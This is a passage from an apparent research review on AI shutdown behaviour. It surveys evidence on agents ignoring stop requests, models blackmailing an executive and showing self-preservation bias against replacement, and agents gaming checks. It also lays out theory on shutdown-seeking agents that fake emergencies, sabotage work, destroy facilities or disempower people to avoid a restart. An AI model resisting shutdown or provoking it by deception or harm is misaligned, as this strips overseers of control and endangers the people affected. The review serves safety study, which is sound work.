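| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | Hidden requests obeyed, out of 32 |
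|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 23.0 | 1 |

Some of the disobedience in the unsigned runs may have been sensible caution, since anyone could have written the message. But in 77 per cent of those non-compliant responses, the agent carried on working without registering a refusal or a delay. The hidden requests show the opposite danger, that an agent will stop for anybody. Gemini almost always obeyed genuine requests but also obeyed most of the fake ones, so a low rate of resistance can partly reflect this readiness to stop.

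The signed figures also leave out some failures to stop, because Biyani and colleagues counted empty or malformed replies as neither compliance nor resistance. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen registered a stop in only 74 per cent of responses and DeepSeek in 72 per cent, well below what their non-compliance rates suggest. Those replies would also matter to someone trying to halt a runaway agent.

Another model then labelled the reasons agents gave for not stopping in the signed runs. The figures are percentages of the non-compliant responses it labelled.

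| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

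Suspicion can't explain every case. Most of the responses that expressed suspicion on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and few agents that doubted a request there used the signature check. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench run, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. It treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

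In all three collections, agents resisted least when the request said the task had been cancelled. This makes sense if agents resist in order to finish their work, because a cancelled task leaves them nothing to finish. However, the next-lowest request met only slightly more resistance, and the requests differed in other ways. On SWE-bench, non-compliance also rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a session to 1.2 per cent near the end, when agents more often said they were almost done.

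Some of the measured resistance is probably confusion. Qwen disobeyed 18 per cent of plain stop orders on SWE-chat, but in nearly half of all labelled non-compliant responses to that order, the model accepted the order and chose the wrong command. The instructions also listed postponing and refusing as options without saying that stopping took priority. The DeepMind team's results suggest that adding a sentence to say so might have lowered the rates.

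The models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the judges gave transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour, at least in programming.

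Biyani and colleagues warn that their test measures whether agents comply with a stop request, not whether they try to prevent that request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. That kind of resistance is more worrying than an open refusal, because an operator who sees a refusal at least knows that something is wrong.

### Threats of replacement

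In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described a test of sixteen models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that the executive was having an affair. When the company also opposed the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, so these rates don't predict how models behave in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

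The test still provides evidence about motive. Some models blackmailed the executive even when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. None did when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. A preference for continuing to operate would explain this pattern more easily than a desire to finish an assigned task.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the Claude models' behavior. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with very little tool use. In an unfamiliar role, they argue, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct,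 although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

Training on examples in which the model avoided misconduct in similar scenarios reduced its misconduct across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also gave good reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3 per cent. The German technology news site heise reports in *Anthropic finds answer* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

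A perfect score on a well-known test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

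Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models prefer to stay in use, without giving them any chance of sabotage. They told a model that it was the current system, gave it test scores showing that a proposed replacement was slightly better, and asked whether to switch. They then repeated the question with the same scores but told the model that it was the replacement. A model that judges only by the scores should give the same advice both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model advised against switching when told it was the current system, but in favour when told it was the replacement.

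Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a rate above 40 per cent. A fast version of Grok 4 reached 78 per cent and GPT-5.2 reached 61 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 3.5 per cent. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. In those cases, models playing the current system often cited switching costs that they dismissed when playing the replacement. The researchers also asked models to advise as a neutral outsider. The most biased models usually gave the same advice as the outsider and as the replacement, but different advice as the current system, so the bias came mainly from refusing to be replaced.

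Direct instructions helped less here than in the maths test. Telling one version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement cut its rate from 77 to 32 per cent. The same instruction cut the rate from 33 to 3 per cent in a version trained to reason at length. Telling that version that it was being evaluated was enough alone to cut the rate to 20 per cent, so some of its apparent fairness may depend on cues that it is being tested.

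These models could only give advice, and advising against an upgrade is very different from blocking one. Each prompt also assigned the model a side, and a model may argue for its side without preferring to continue. Migliarini and colleagues accept that their rate measures choices, not the motives behind them. A low rate can also be misleading. When they used published scores for real models, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse results, so it may just have been deferential.

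### What the tests reveal about motive

The goal of finishing the task explains the results of the interrupted-task experiments better than a goal of survival does. Models complied with shutdown once the maths problems were done, and the output of some coding agents explicitly put the task first. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise attributes such behaviour to goal pursuit by systems with tools and some awareness of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

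This is only partly reassuring, because a drive to finish the task also leads Russell's coffee robot to disable its off switch. The source of the goal matters. If it comes from the user's instructions, another instruction can put shutdown ahead of it, as in the DeepMind experiment. If the agent picked up the goal in training and nobody knows about it, an operator can't be sure that an instruction will outrank it. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the agent's instructions, and they expect that agents with misaligned goals of their own may resist more.

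The replacement tests are better evidence of a preference for continuing, but imitation of fiction or loyalty to an assigned role could produce the same results. Asking models doesn't settle whether they have this preference. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study in which models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. Migliarini and colleagues worry instead that such training teaches models to deny the wish while still acting on it.

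Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. None of the studies was realistic enough to show with much confidence how models behave in actual use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible research on the most dangerous abilities can ever be that realistic, presumably because a fully realistic test of whether an agent can escape control would give it a real chance to escape.

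## What provoking shutdown costs, and whether AI models do it

Researchers have often tested whether AI models resist shutdown, but they have hardly studied whether models provoke it, so most claims about the harm rest on argument. An agent that wants to be shut down may only leave its users with an unfinished job, or it may hurt people, depending on what it believes about its shutdown button and what it can do if it can't reach the button.

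### From unfinished work to deliberate harm

The table sets out five ways such an agent can do damage, starting with the mildest.

| What the agent does | What it must believe | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before doing its work | Stopping is better than carrying on | Reach its own button |
| Works badly or annoyingly | People switch off agents that perform poorly | Perform worse than it could |
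| Deceives the people who hold the button | They will act on evidence that it can alter | Produce false evidence that survives their checks |
| Does harm to alarm them | They will respond to the harm by pressing the button | Damage something they care about |
| Destroys more than itself | Its own end is incomplete or uncertain while other things survive | Reach its copies, or use very destructive means |

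People lose least when the agent can press its own shutdown button. Conitzer worries that an agent that can't would neglect its task and spend all its time looking for a way to shut down. He thinks developers can avoid this by making it better for the agent to give up after a short unsuccessful search and work on its task, at least for a good while.

An agent can also make people want to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an agent that had learned to hack might use that skill to annoy or scare people into switching it off. An agent that works badly in order to be switched off has a reason to make its failures obvious. If a translation agent returns gibberish, someone will probably switch it off soon, and nobody will rely on the translation. An agent that sabotaged its work but wanted to keep running would hide its mistakes, and people might act on them for months. But obvious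 failures do little damage only if people react quickly.

If people don't react, the agent could frighten them with a false alarm. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an agent that has an incentive to "scare the user" because it expects a better score after shutdown. A false alarm can do more harm than the shutdown. If an agent at a waterworks invented signs of contamination, the company might cut off a town's supply while it investigated. Operators who had fallen for several false alarms might also hesitate over the next alarm, even if it was real. Their hesitation would give the agent a reason to try something more convincing than a report.

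Real damage is more convincing, and the possibility that an agent would do it on purpose is why Soares and colleagues call an incentive to cause a press "potentially very dangerous". Designers might hope to prevent this by making the agent's task score fall steeply whenever it does damage. The three-timestep model shows why that may not work. In this example, the agent can do its ordinary work, fake a fault or wreck the site:

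| First action | Task score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown pays 11 | Expected utility if shutdown pays 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10 | 1 per cent | 10.01 | 10.02 |
| Fake a fault | 9 | 50 per cent | 10.00 | 10.50 |
| Wreck the site | −90 | 99 per cent | 9.99 | 10.98 |

The agent works normally if shutdown is worth 11 points to it, but wrecks the site if shutdown is worth 12, even though its task function scores wrecking the site 100 points below ordinary work. It would get that low score only if nobody pressed the shutdown button, and somebody almost certainly would after so much damage. With these numbers, the agent never fakes a fault, and wrecking the site is its best option once shutdown is worth more than about 11.02 points.

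The example assumes that the agent gets the same reward for shutdown whatever it did beforehand, and that it can't press the button itself. If it could, it would get the 12 points immediately and have no reason to damage anything. Keeping a shutdown-seeking agent away from its button can therefore make it more dangerous. But an agent that relies on people to press the button needs them alive and able to do so, which somewhat limits the harm.

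### Destroying more than itself

That limit disappears if the agent can shut itself down in some other way. Even Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent with access to a bomb might choose to destroy itself along with much of the population.

What a shutdown-seeking agent does also depends on what it considers itself to be. An agent that identifies with a single running program has nothing left to do once that program stops. An agent that identifies with all its copies, or with every similar system, might try to destroy the world to ensure none survived. A mistake in training could also produce an odd goal, such as shutting down as many times as possible, and the agent would then need people or machines to keep restarting it.

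Ordinary caution about shutting down could also lead an agent to do damage. Conitzer considers an agent that launches other powerful AI systems before it stops, to make sure it really has stopped. He also imagines one that could shut down at once but first makes large changes to the world so that neither its shutdown plan nor its backup plan can fail.

An agent might even help other AIs shut down, leaving everyone else somewhat worse off. Conitzer reasons that similar agents probably make similar decisions, so by helping the others, the agent gains evidence that they will help it. Evidential decision theory can recommend this because it judges an act partly by what it is evidence for. Causal decision theory can't, because helping the others doesn't cause the agent's own shutdown.

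Goldstein and Robinson discuss an agent that fears it will get only one attempt at shutting down. It might first take power away from people so that nobody could stop it from trying again. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the agent would do better to make a reasonable attempt straight away, because people might block an agent that was trying to disempower them. People who noticed could also simply let it shut down. This answer is good if the agent has a reliable way to stop, but weaker if strong barriers make a first attempt likely to fail, because the agent then has less to lose by preparing.

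An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown can provoke one while resisting permanent shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that it might set up cyber defences before shutting down, so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off.

### Depending on a system that may stop

An agent can do great harm just by stopping, if it stops late enough. Conitzer describes a very powerful system that wants to shut down but can't get past the barriers around its shutdown button. It does useful work for years before it finds a way to stop, and by then people depend on it, perhaps for their survival.

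Even a small chance of this grows over time. If the system has a 1 per cent chance each month of finding a way past its barriers, it has about an 11 per cent chance of doing so within a year and about a 70 per cent chance within ten years. By then people may have let their other ways of doing the work disappear. Conitzer therefore recommends barriers that an agent will get past either immediately or never. An agent that could get past such a barrier would do so while people were still testing it.

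People might be able to return to an earlier, slightly less capable version of the system that never found a way past its barriers. Conitzer thinks this could work if the shutdown didn't do too much damage too quickly. But the system may have escaped because something in the world changed, such as the publication of a new discovery, and earlier versions could then use that discovery too. Every other copy of the current version could as well, so identical backups might fail at the same time.

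The agent in this case needs only to keep its preference for shutdown and eventually get an opportunity to act on it. It doesn't need to lie, threaten anyone or misunderstand what it is.

### Leaving a conversation

A model seeks its own shutdown only if it acts to stop running altogether. Language models sometimes stop of their own accord, but usually in a more limited way. A model that leaves a task keeps running. If it ends a conversation, that user can't continue the exchange, but the model still answers everyone else.

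Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, tested how often models end conversations when they have the option. A model could leave by calling a tool, outputting a set phrase or answering an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave, depending on the version of the test. The researchers had three open-weight models respond to each user message from real ChatGPT conversations. The models left 0.28 to 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

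Those figures are probably too high. Models tended to leave more often when a different model had written the earlier replies, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. The inserted question also produced false positives about 22 per cent of the time. Adjusting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate a real rate of 0.06 to 7 per cent.

Models left for many reasons, including abuse, harmful requests, disgusting subjects and users who insisted that they themselves were the assistant. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, because it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. This resembles the setbacks that make shutdown more attractive to an agent in the theoretical models. Some models also left when a user told them they were about to be shut down and asked if they were scared, although leaving would not bring the shutdown closer.

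Ensign and colleagues found that leaving a conversation was distinct from refusing a request. In up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, models left without refusing. Prompts designed to get round a model's safety training reduced refusals but tended to increase departures. However, which prompts made a model leave varied substantially with the method, so the results don't show a stable preference. The researchers had also offered the exit themselves, so a model that uses it is closer to an agent pressing a button it has permission to press than to one that manipulates its operators.

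Some companies have given models a similar option in ordinary use. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that Anthropic added this ability partly because Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message in the old one.

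The feature lets Claude end a conversation but gives it no control over whether the model keeps running. Even if each conversation is a separate agent, so that ending one is a small shutdown, Claude is using a control that its developer provided, and the user knows what happened.

### Abandoning a task

Leaving a task can be the safest thing for an agent to do. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested agents that were told to quit if every possible next action might cause harm, or if they needed more information to act safely. These agents had permission to stop and had to explain why they did.

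Other models have given up because they misunderstood their situation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its orders had arrived, wrongly believed that ten days without sales meant failure, and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging a daily fee of $2, the model tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused instructions to continue.

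In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed and stopped doing anything useful. Hundreds of messages later it begged for something to do, which an agent trying to get itself shut down would be unlikely to do. It eventually realised that its products had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales. Both models had misread their circumstances, and Sonnet closed a business rather than shutting itself down. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the runs provide little evidence of how often current agents give up.

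More recent versions of Gemini have produced messages that sound closer to self-destruction. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) quotes one that Duncan Haldane posted online, in which Gemini wrote "I quit", recommended finding a more competent assistant and said it would delete all the files it had created. Deleting them would have destroyed the project but left the model running. Windows Central reported a similar episode in which Gemini failed to fix a bug while building a compiler and filled the screen with self-criticism. The user described it as trapped in a loop. A malfunction that repeats despairing language would explain these messages even if Gemini had no plan to stop running.

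*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers tried to manipulate AI agents that had email accounts and lasting memory files, describes an agent called Ash that agreed to leave a chat server. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them rejected every remedy it offered and eventually demanded that it leave. Ash agreed and said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, though it kept replying because it had no way to ignore messages. It refused to delete its whole memory file, and when its owner said it could stay, it agreed at once.

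In a separate test, an impostor used the name of Ash's owner in a new private channel. Ash accepted a request to shut down and deleted its memory files. In both cases, an agent gave in to people who wanted it gone. Ash didn't manipulate anyone into stopping it, but an agent that gives in this easily could still fail its real owner.

### Misbehaviour after failure and distress

Two 2026 studies looked at misbehaviour in models that were failing or that researchers had put into something like distress. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that simply rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made it express more frustration and break more rules. For example, it looked at an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced the frustration.

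If an operator shut Gemma down for cheating, it would look as if the model had failed and then misbehaved to provoke the shutdown. But the model can also use the answer key to stop failing, so its cheating gives no reason to think that it was trying to get shut down.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) tested behaviour closer to self-destruction in *The Pain Axis*. They identified a pattern in models' internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear and other unpleasant states. They then strengthened this pattern in Qwen 2.5 models, either while the models ran or through further training, and gave them buttons to press, some of which would delete the user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the model's own weights. The altered models chose these harmful buttons in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to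 5 per cent for unaltered models.

An agent trying to shut itself down would have a reason to delete its own weights, but not someone's photos. The models often chose harmful buttons even when they got nothing in return. Given a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, the altered 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain pattern disrupts a model's avoidance of harm more than it makes the model try to escape. The models also pressed the buttons directly, so they didn't have to persuade anyone.

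### How to test for provocation

None of these studies tests whether a model will misbehave to get a person to shut it down, and no published experiment appears to have done so. One way to test it would be to give an agent a long, tedious task and let it delete records from a dummy database. Deleting them should give it no help with the task, so that cheating couldn't explain the results. A supervisor would watch, and the researchers would vary only what they told the agent about the consequences:

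| What the agent learns beforehand | What the result could show |
|---|---|
| The supervisor will record deletions but take no action | How often the agent deletes records for other reasons |
| After a deletion, the supervisor will move the agent to a new task | More deletions would suggest that it wants to leave the task |
| After a deletion, the supervisor will shut the agent down permanently | More deletions than when it only changes task would suggest that it wants shutdown |
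| The supervisor will do the same, but the agent can also shut itself down | Fewer deletions would suggest that it had been using them to get shut down |

Every version would need the same history of failures and rejected answers, since the Gemma results show that these can cause misbehaviour on their own. The researchers would also need many runs. If agents deleted records in 10 per cent of runs when this had no consequence and in 12 per cent when it led to shutdown, a thousand runs of each version wouldn't reliably distinguish the difference from chance, but four thousand of each probably would.

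Another version could let the agent ask for shutdown or report a false fault before it deleted anything, to show whether it tries milder methods first. The researchers should also test a model they have trained to prefer shutdown. If that model never deleted a record to get itself stopped, the test might be unable to detect attempts to provoke shutdown, so a low rate in ordinary models would be weak evidence that they don't make such attempts.

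## Whether provoking shutdown is the less dangerous failure

There are no experiments on provoking shutdown to compare with those on resisting it, so the claim that provocation is less dangerous has to rest on argument. The simplest argument is that an agent stops when it succeeds in provoking shutdown, whereas one that succeeds in resisting continues whatever damage it was doing. The purchasing agent that wasted £2,000 a day, for example, would waste no more money once it was switched off.

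Gunter and colleagues expect agents that gather power but don't resist shutdown to do limited damage, because people would shut such an agent down as soon as they noticed what it was doing. The agent would also have no reason to hide its intentions while it gained the strength to act on them.

This reasoning implies a limit on how long the harm lasts, but not on how severe it is. An agent that blows up a chemical plant to get switched off does no harm afterwards, but it has already destroyed the plant. Gunter and colleagues also consider agents that might deceive people to avoid shutdown, but an agent can also deceive people to get shut down. Since the danger from provocation all comes before shutdown, whether it is the less dangerous failure depends on what the agent does until then.

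### Making sure of success

Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown-seeking agent will behave better than most because it can finish its task. With many other goals, even ones that sound modest, an agent never finishes. Suppose an agent's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes them, but it may have miscounted, so it makes more. After a million it is 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but it keeps going to reduce the remaining chance of failure. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and warn that the agent could use up so many resources that it ends up competing with people for them.

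The argument needs to assume that the agent maximises expected utility, never gives a probability of zero to anything that could happen, and has a utility function that rewards only reaching the goal. If success is worth 1, a new factory that halves the remaining doubt adds 0.000005 to the agent's expected utility. The gain is tiny, but the utility function doesn't penalise building the factory.

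Asking an agent for exactly a thousand paperclips removes its reason to make extra ones, though it may still keep recounting them. A deadline also helps, unless the agent is unsure of the date.

An agent that has shut down can't recount anything, so it must take any precautions before its first successful attempt. This makes it safer than the paperclip maker in this respect, but it may still take precautions. Suppose a button works 99 per cent of the time and a week of preparation would raise this to 99.9 per cent. The agent gains by preparing if nobody can interfere during that week. If there is a 2 per cent chance that people will permanently block the button, it does better to press now. It also has little reason to prepare if it can press again after a failure. The entrenchment argument is therefore strongest for an agent with a reliable button and a good reason not to wait, and weakest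 for one so powerful that it can wait safely.

The agent must also value shutdown itself rather than the button press that triggers it. Conitzer points out that if pressing the button doesn't stop the agent, the agent may acquire resources to make sure that the press registered, or press the button over and over. Goldstein and Robinson describe how training could produce this problem. If designers reward the agent for pressing a button, it may come to value the press and then resist shutdown, disabling the mechanism so that it can keep pressing.

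### Knowing that it has stopped

Goldstein and Robinson's second argument is that perhaps no agent can wrongly believe that it has ceased to exist, although it can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips. They cite Descartes, who argued that anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. An agent that is still thinking therefore knows that it hasn't shut down, so it need not worry about mistaking failure for success.

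As they say, this works only if shutting down means ceasing to exist. Elsewhere they suggest a more practical definition, on which an agent has shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. An agent could still be running slowly below that threshold, or could misread the meter and wrongly think it was below. It would then have the same reason to check as the paperclip maker. An agent that identifies with all its copies has a similar problem, because it can be certain that one copy is running without knowing whether others are.

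An agent also has to choose its method before it knows whether the method will work or whether the shutdown will last. It can use Descartes's argument afterwards to conclude that an attempt failed, but not beforehand to predict that one will succeed. The argument is most useful to an agent that wants only to end its present run on a single machine and doesn't care what happens later.

### Switching the agent back on

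After an agent provokes its own shutdown, people can examine and correct the stopped system, which they cannot do if an agent successfully resists shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson consider this opportunity the main benefit of shutdown as a goal, since it "allows us to fail in a safe way so that we may try again".

In a 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson wrote that an agent that succeeded in manipulating people would do them no significant harm, because the only result would be its own shutdown. The published version omits this claim and accepts that a manipulative agent might behave as annoyingly or dangerously as it could. The change was sensible, because people can fix the agent's design and try again, but they may not be able to undo the damage it did.

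Developers also have to use the opportunity to study the system after a shutdown. Conitzer asks whether they would study a system that had unexpectedly shut itself down, or would just make shutdown harder and turn the system back on. Competition could push them towards the second. They would then lose some work with each shutdown and learn very little from it.

*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post, proposes an AI with the priorities of a cartoon character who wants to cease existing but can do so only after finishing a task. It recommends making shutdown too easy for the AI rather than too hard. If the AI stops when it shouldn't have, people "can always turn it back on again", though the post advises thinking hard before doing so.

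An agent that wants to stay off for good has a reason to prevent people from turning it back on. One reader of the post objects that such an agent would do best to create a successor, have it kill everyone, and then shut down. A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft suggests that the agent might permanently disempower humanity first, because otherwise there would be a small chance of somebody reviving it.

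Designers could instead aim for a desire for temporary shutdown. Such an agent doesn't mind being restarted, but it might mind never being restarted, particularly if it also has a task it hopes to resume. It may therefore act against people to make sure it is restarted. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to defend itself before it shuts down, and think an agent that wants permanent shutdown has less reason to. However, an agent that wants permanent shutdown may still act against people to prevent a restart.

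Goldstein and Robinson's closest reply is their footnote about an agent that fears it will get only one attempt at shutdown: attacking first is riskier than trying straight away, and people could simply let it stop. Some invented numbers show how well this carries over to the fear of being restarted. Say the agent values staying off for good at 1 and any other outcome at 0:

| What the agent does | What people do afterwards | Value to the agent |
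|---|---|---|
| Shuts down quietly | Restart it 20 per cent of the time | 0.80 |
| Shuts down quietly | Restart it 5 per cent of the time | 0.95 |
| Attacks first and succeeds half the time | After a failed attack, stop it but restart it for study 30 per cent of the time | 0.85 |

The agent attacks if people restart quietly shut-down agents 20 per cent of the time, and shuts down quietly if they do so only 5 per cent of the time. The first half of the footnoted reply is weak here because the agent loses so little if its attack fails. People who defeat an attacker usually want to switch it off, which achieves most of the agent's goal. The second half doesn't help either, because permission to shut down doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay off.

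A policy of never restarting an agent that stops quietly would help if the agent believed it. But the policy conflicts with the plan to correct the agent and try again. Developers could instead keep the agent's records, study them without running it, and build a replacement. This might not be enough if the agent regards the replacement as itself.

### Copies and helpers left running

Shutting down one agent doesn't stop the systems it has started. Suppose people promise an agent that they will shut it down once it has produced enough paperclips. It may build helper programs to speed up production, and those helpers may not want to stop. Goldstein and Robinson think this is manageable. An agent that builds a helper has the same worry as people who build an agent: the helper may learn the wrong goal. Since a desire for shutdown is a general way to make a system safe, the agent has a reason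 to give its helpers that desire too.

This reply overlooks that people want their creations to remain safe because they will have to live with them, while an agent that expects to be shut down next week only needs its helpers to behave until then. The agent may even find that helpers that don't want to shut down work better. A commenter on the 2023 draft says that shutdown-seeking systems aren't very helpful if they predictably produce versions of themselves that don't want to shut down.

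An agent that wants to be shut down may leave behind a helper that resists shutdown, in which case shutting down the agent doesn't end the activity it began. Gunter and colleagues allow for a stricter test that counts an agent as safely shut down only if it has created no remote subagents, though they admit that this may be hard to measure. A designer who accepts that an agent will sometimes provoke shutdown would still need to require, as Soares and colleagues do, that its helpers obey shutdown commands too.

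### The cheapest route to shutdown

An agent that wants to be off will choose whichever route gets it there at the lowest cost to itself. Suppose it values shutdown at 1 and loses 0.01 for every hour it has to wait or work. The numbers are again only illustrative:

| Route | Hours | Chance that it works | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press its own button | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finish the task, after which people have promised to press | 40 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
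| Fake an emergency | 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The agent presses its own shutdown button if it can reach it. It then does no work, and it harms nobody as long as the shutdown itself is harmless. If people take the button away, the agent could be useful, but faking an emergency is slightly better for it than working on the 40-hour task. It would work honestly on a 20-hour task, which would be worth 0.75 to it. It would also work honestly on the 40-hour task if people checked alarms carefully enough that a fake one succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, because faking would then be worth 0.38.

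Whether an agent that wants to be shut down is dangerous depends on the routes to shutdown available to it. Goldstein and Robinson say the easiest route should be "simply doing what we ask of it". This is easiest to arrange for short tasks that people can check. A capable agent would be most valuable on long, difficult tasks, but those are also where getting itself shut down with a false alarm would save it the most time. Martin and colleagues also call it "a significant design challenge" to give an agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

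An agent that wants to stay on makes the same kind of comparison and may also find that deceiving people is its best option. A capable agent that wants to be shut down but can't get to its shutdown button therefore has as much reason to manipulate people as one that resists shutdown, although it wants them to turn it off rather than leave it on.

An agent that wants to be shut down also has less reason to fear how people will respond to its threats. If an agent threatens to corrupt a hospital's records unless it gets more computing power, the hospital will probably try to switch it off, so the threat is risky for the agent. If its only demand is to be switched off, the same response gives it what it wants, so the prospect of shutdown, which normally deters visible misbehaviour, encourages it.

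The hospital can at least end the danger by pressing the button, without trusting the agent to keep a bargain. An agent that received extra computing power might make another threat. When one reader of the Meeseeks post asked whether the AI would bully its operators into shutting it down, another suggested that this would be "a relatively benign failure mode". That seems right if the bullying is only talk and the operators give in quickly, but it is wrong if the agent first corrupts some records to prove that it is serious.

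In a draft, Goldstein and Robinson suggested restoring the deterrent with two buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown the agent wants and one for a "sad" shutdown it wants to avoid. People could threaten a misbehaving agent with the sad button. But the agent would then have a reason to resist that button, and people would need it to work exactly when the agent was misbehaving.

### Which way to err

A designer who wants a neutral agent may not be able to set the payoff for shutdown exactly. Setting it too low leads to resistance and setting it too high leads to provocation, and these errors do harm at different rates. A resisting agent may do no harm in a run when nobody needs to stop it, but an agent that strongly prefers shutdown will try to get shut down in almost every run.

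Let *p* be the chance that people need to stop the agent during a run, and *R* the extra damage if they can't. Let *W* be the value of the work lost when an agent gets itself shut down, and *M* the damage it does on the way. Compared with a neutral agent, a resisting one loses *pR* per run on average and a provoking one loses *W* + *M*. An error on the high side is therefore the cheaper one when

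*W* + *M* < *pR*.

Suppose people need to stop the agent in 1 run out of 100, a blocked shutdown does 5,000 units of harm, and the agent's work is worth 10 units. Resistance then causes an average loss of 50 units per run. Provocation loses only the 10 units of work if the agent can quietly press its own button, but the loss rises to 210 if it fakes an emergency that does 200 units of damage.

The designer also has to choose a target payoff. In the three-timestep model, the agent left the button alone when its payoff for shutdown was between 7.75 and 10.25. Suppose the actual payoff may miss the target by up to 3 points in either direction, with every error equally likely. For simplicity, assume the same range for both kinds of provocation.

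| Target payoff | Chance that the agent resists | Chance that it provokes | Expected loss per run if it presses its own button | Expected loss per run if it fakes an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.25 | 58 per cent | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 9 | 29 per cent | 29 per cent | 18 | 76 |
| 10.75 | 0 | 58 per cent | 6 | 123 |

The chance of a safe agent is 42 per cent in every row, so moving the target only exchanges one failure for the other. The designer should aim high if the agent has a harmless way to stop, and low if its best option is a false emergency. Aiming for the middle is never best here, but it would be if the designer could keep errors within 1 point, because a target of 9 would then avoid both failures.

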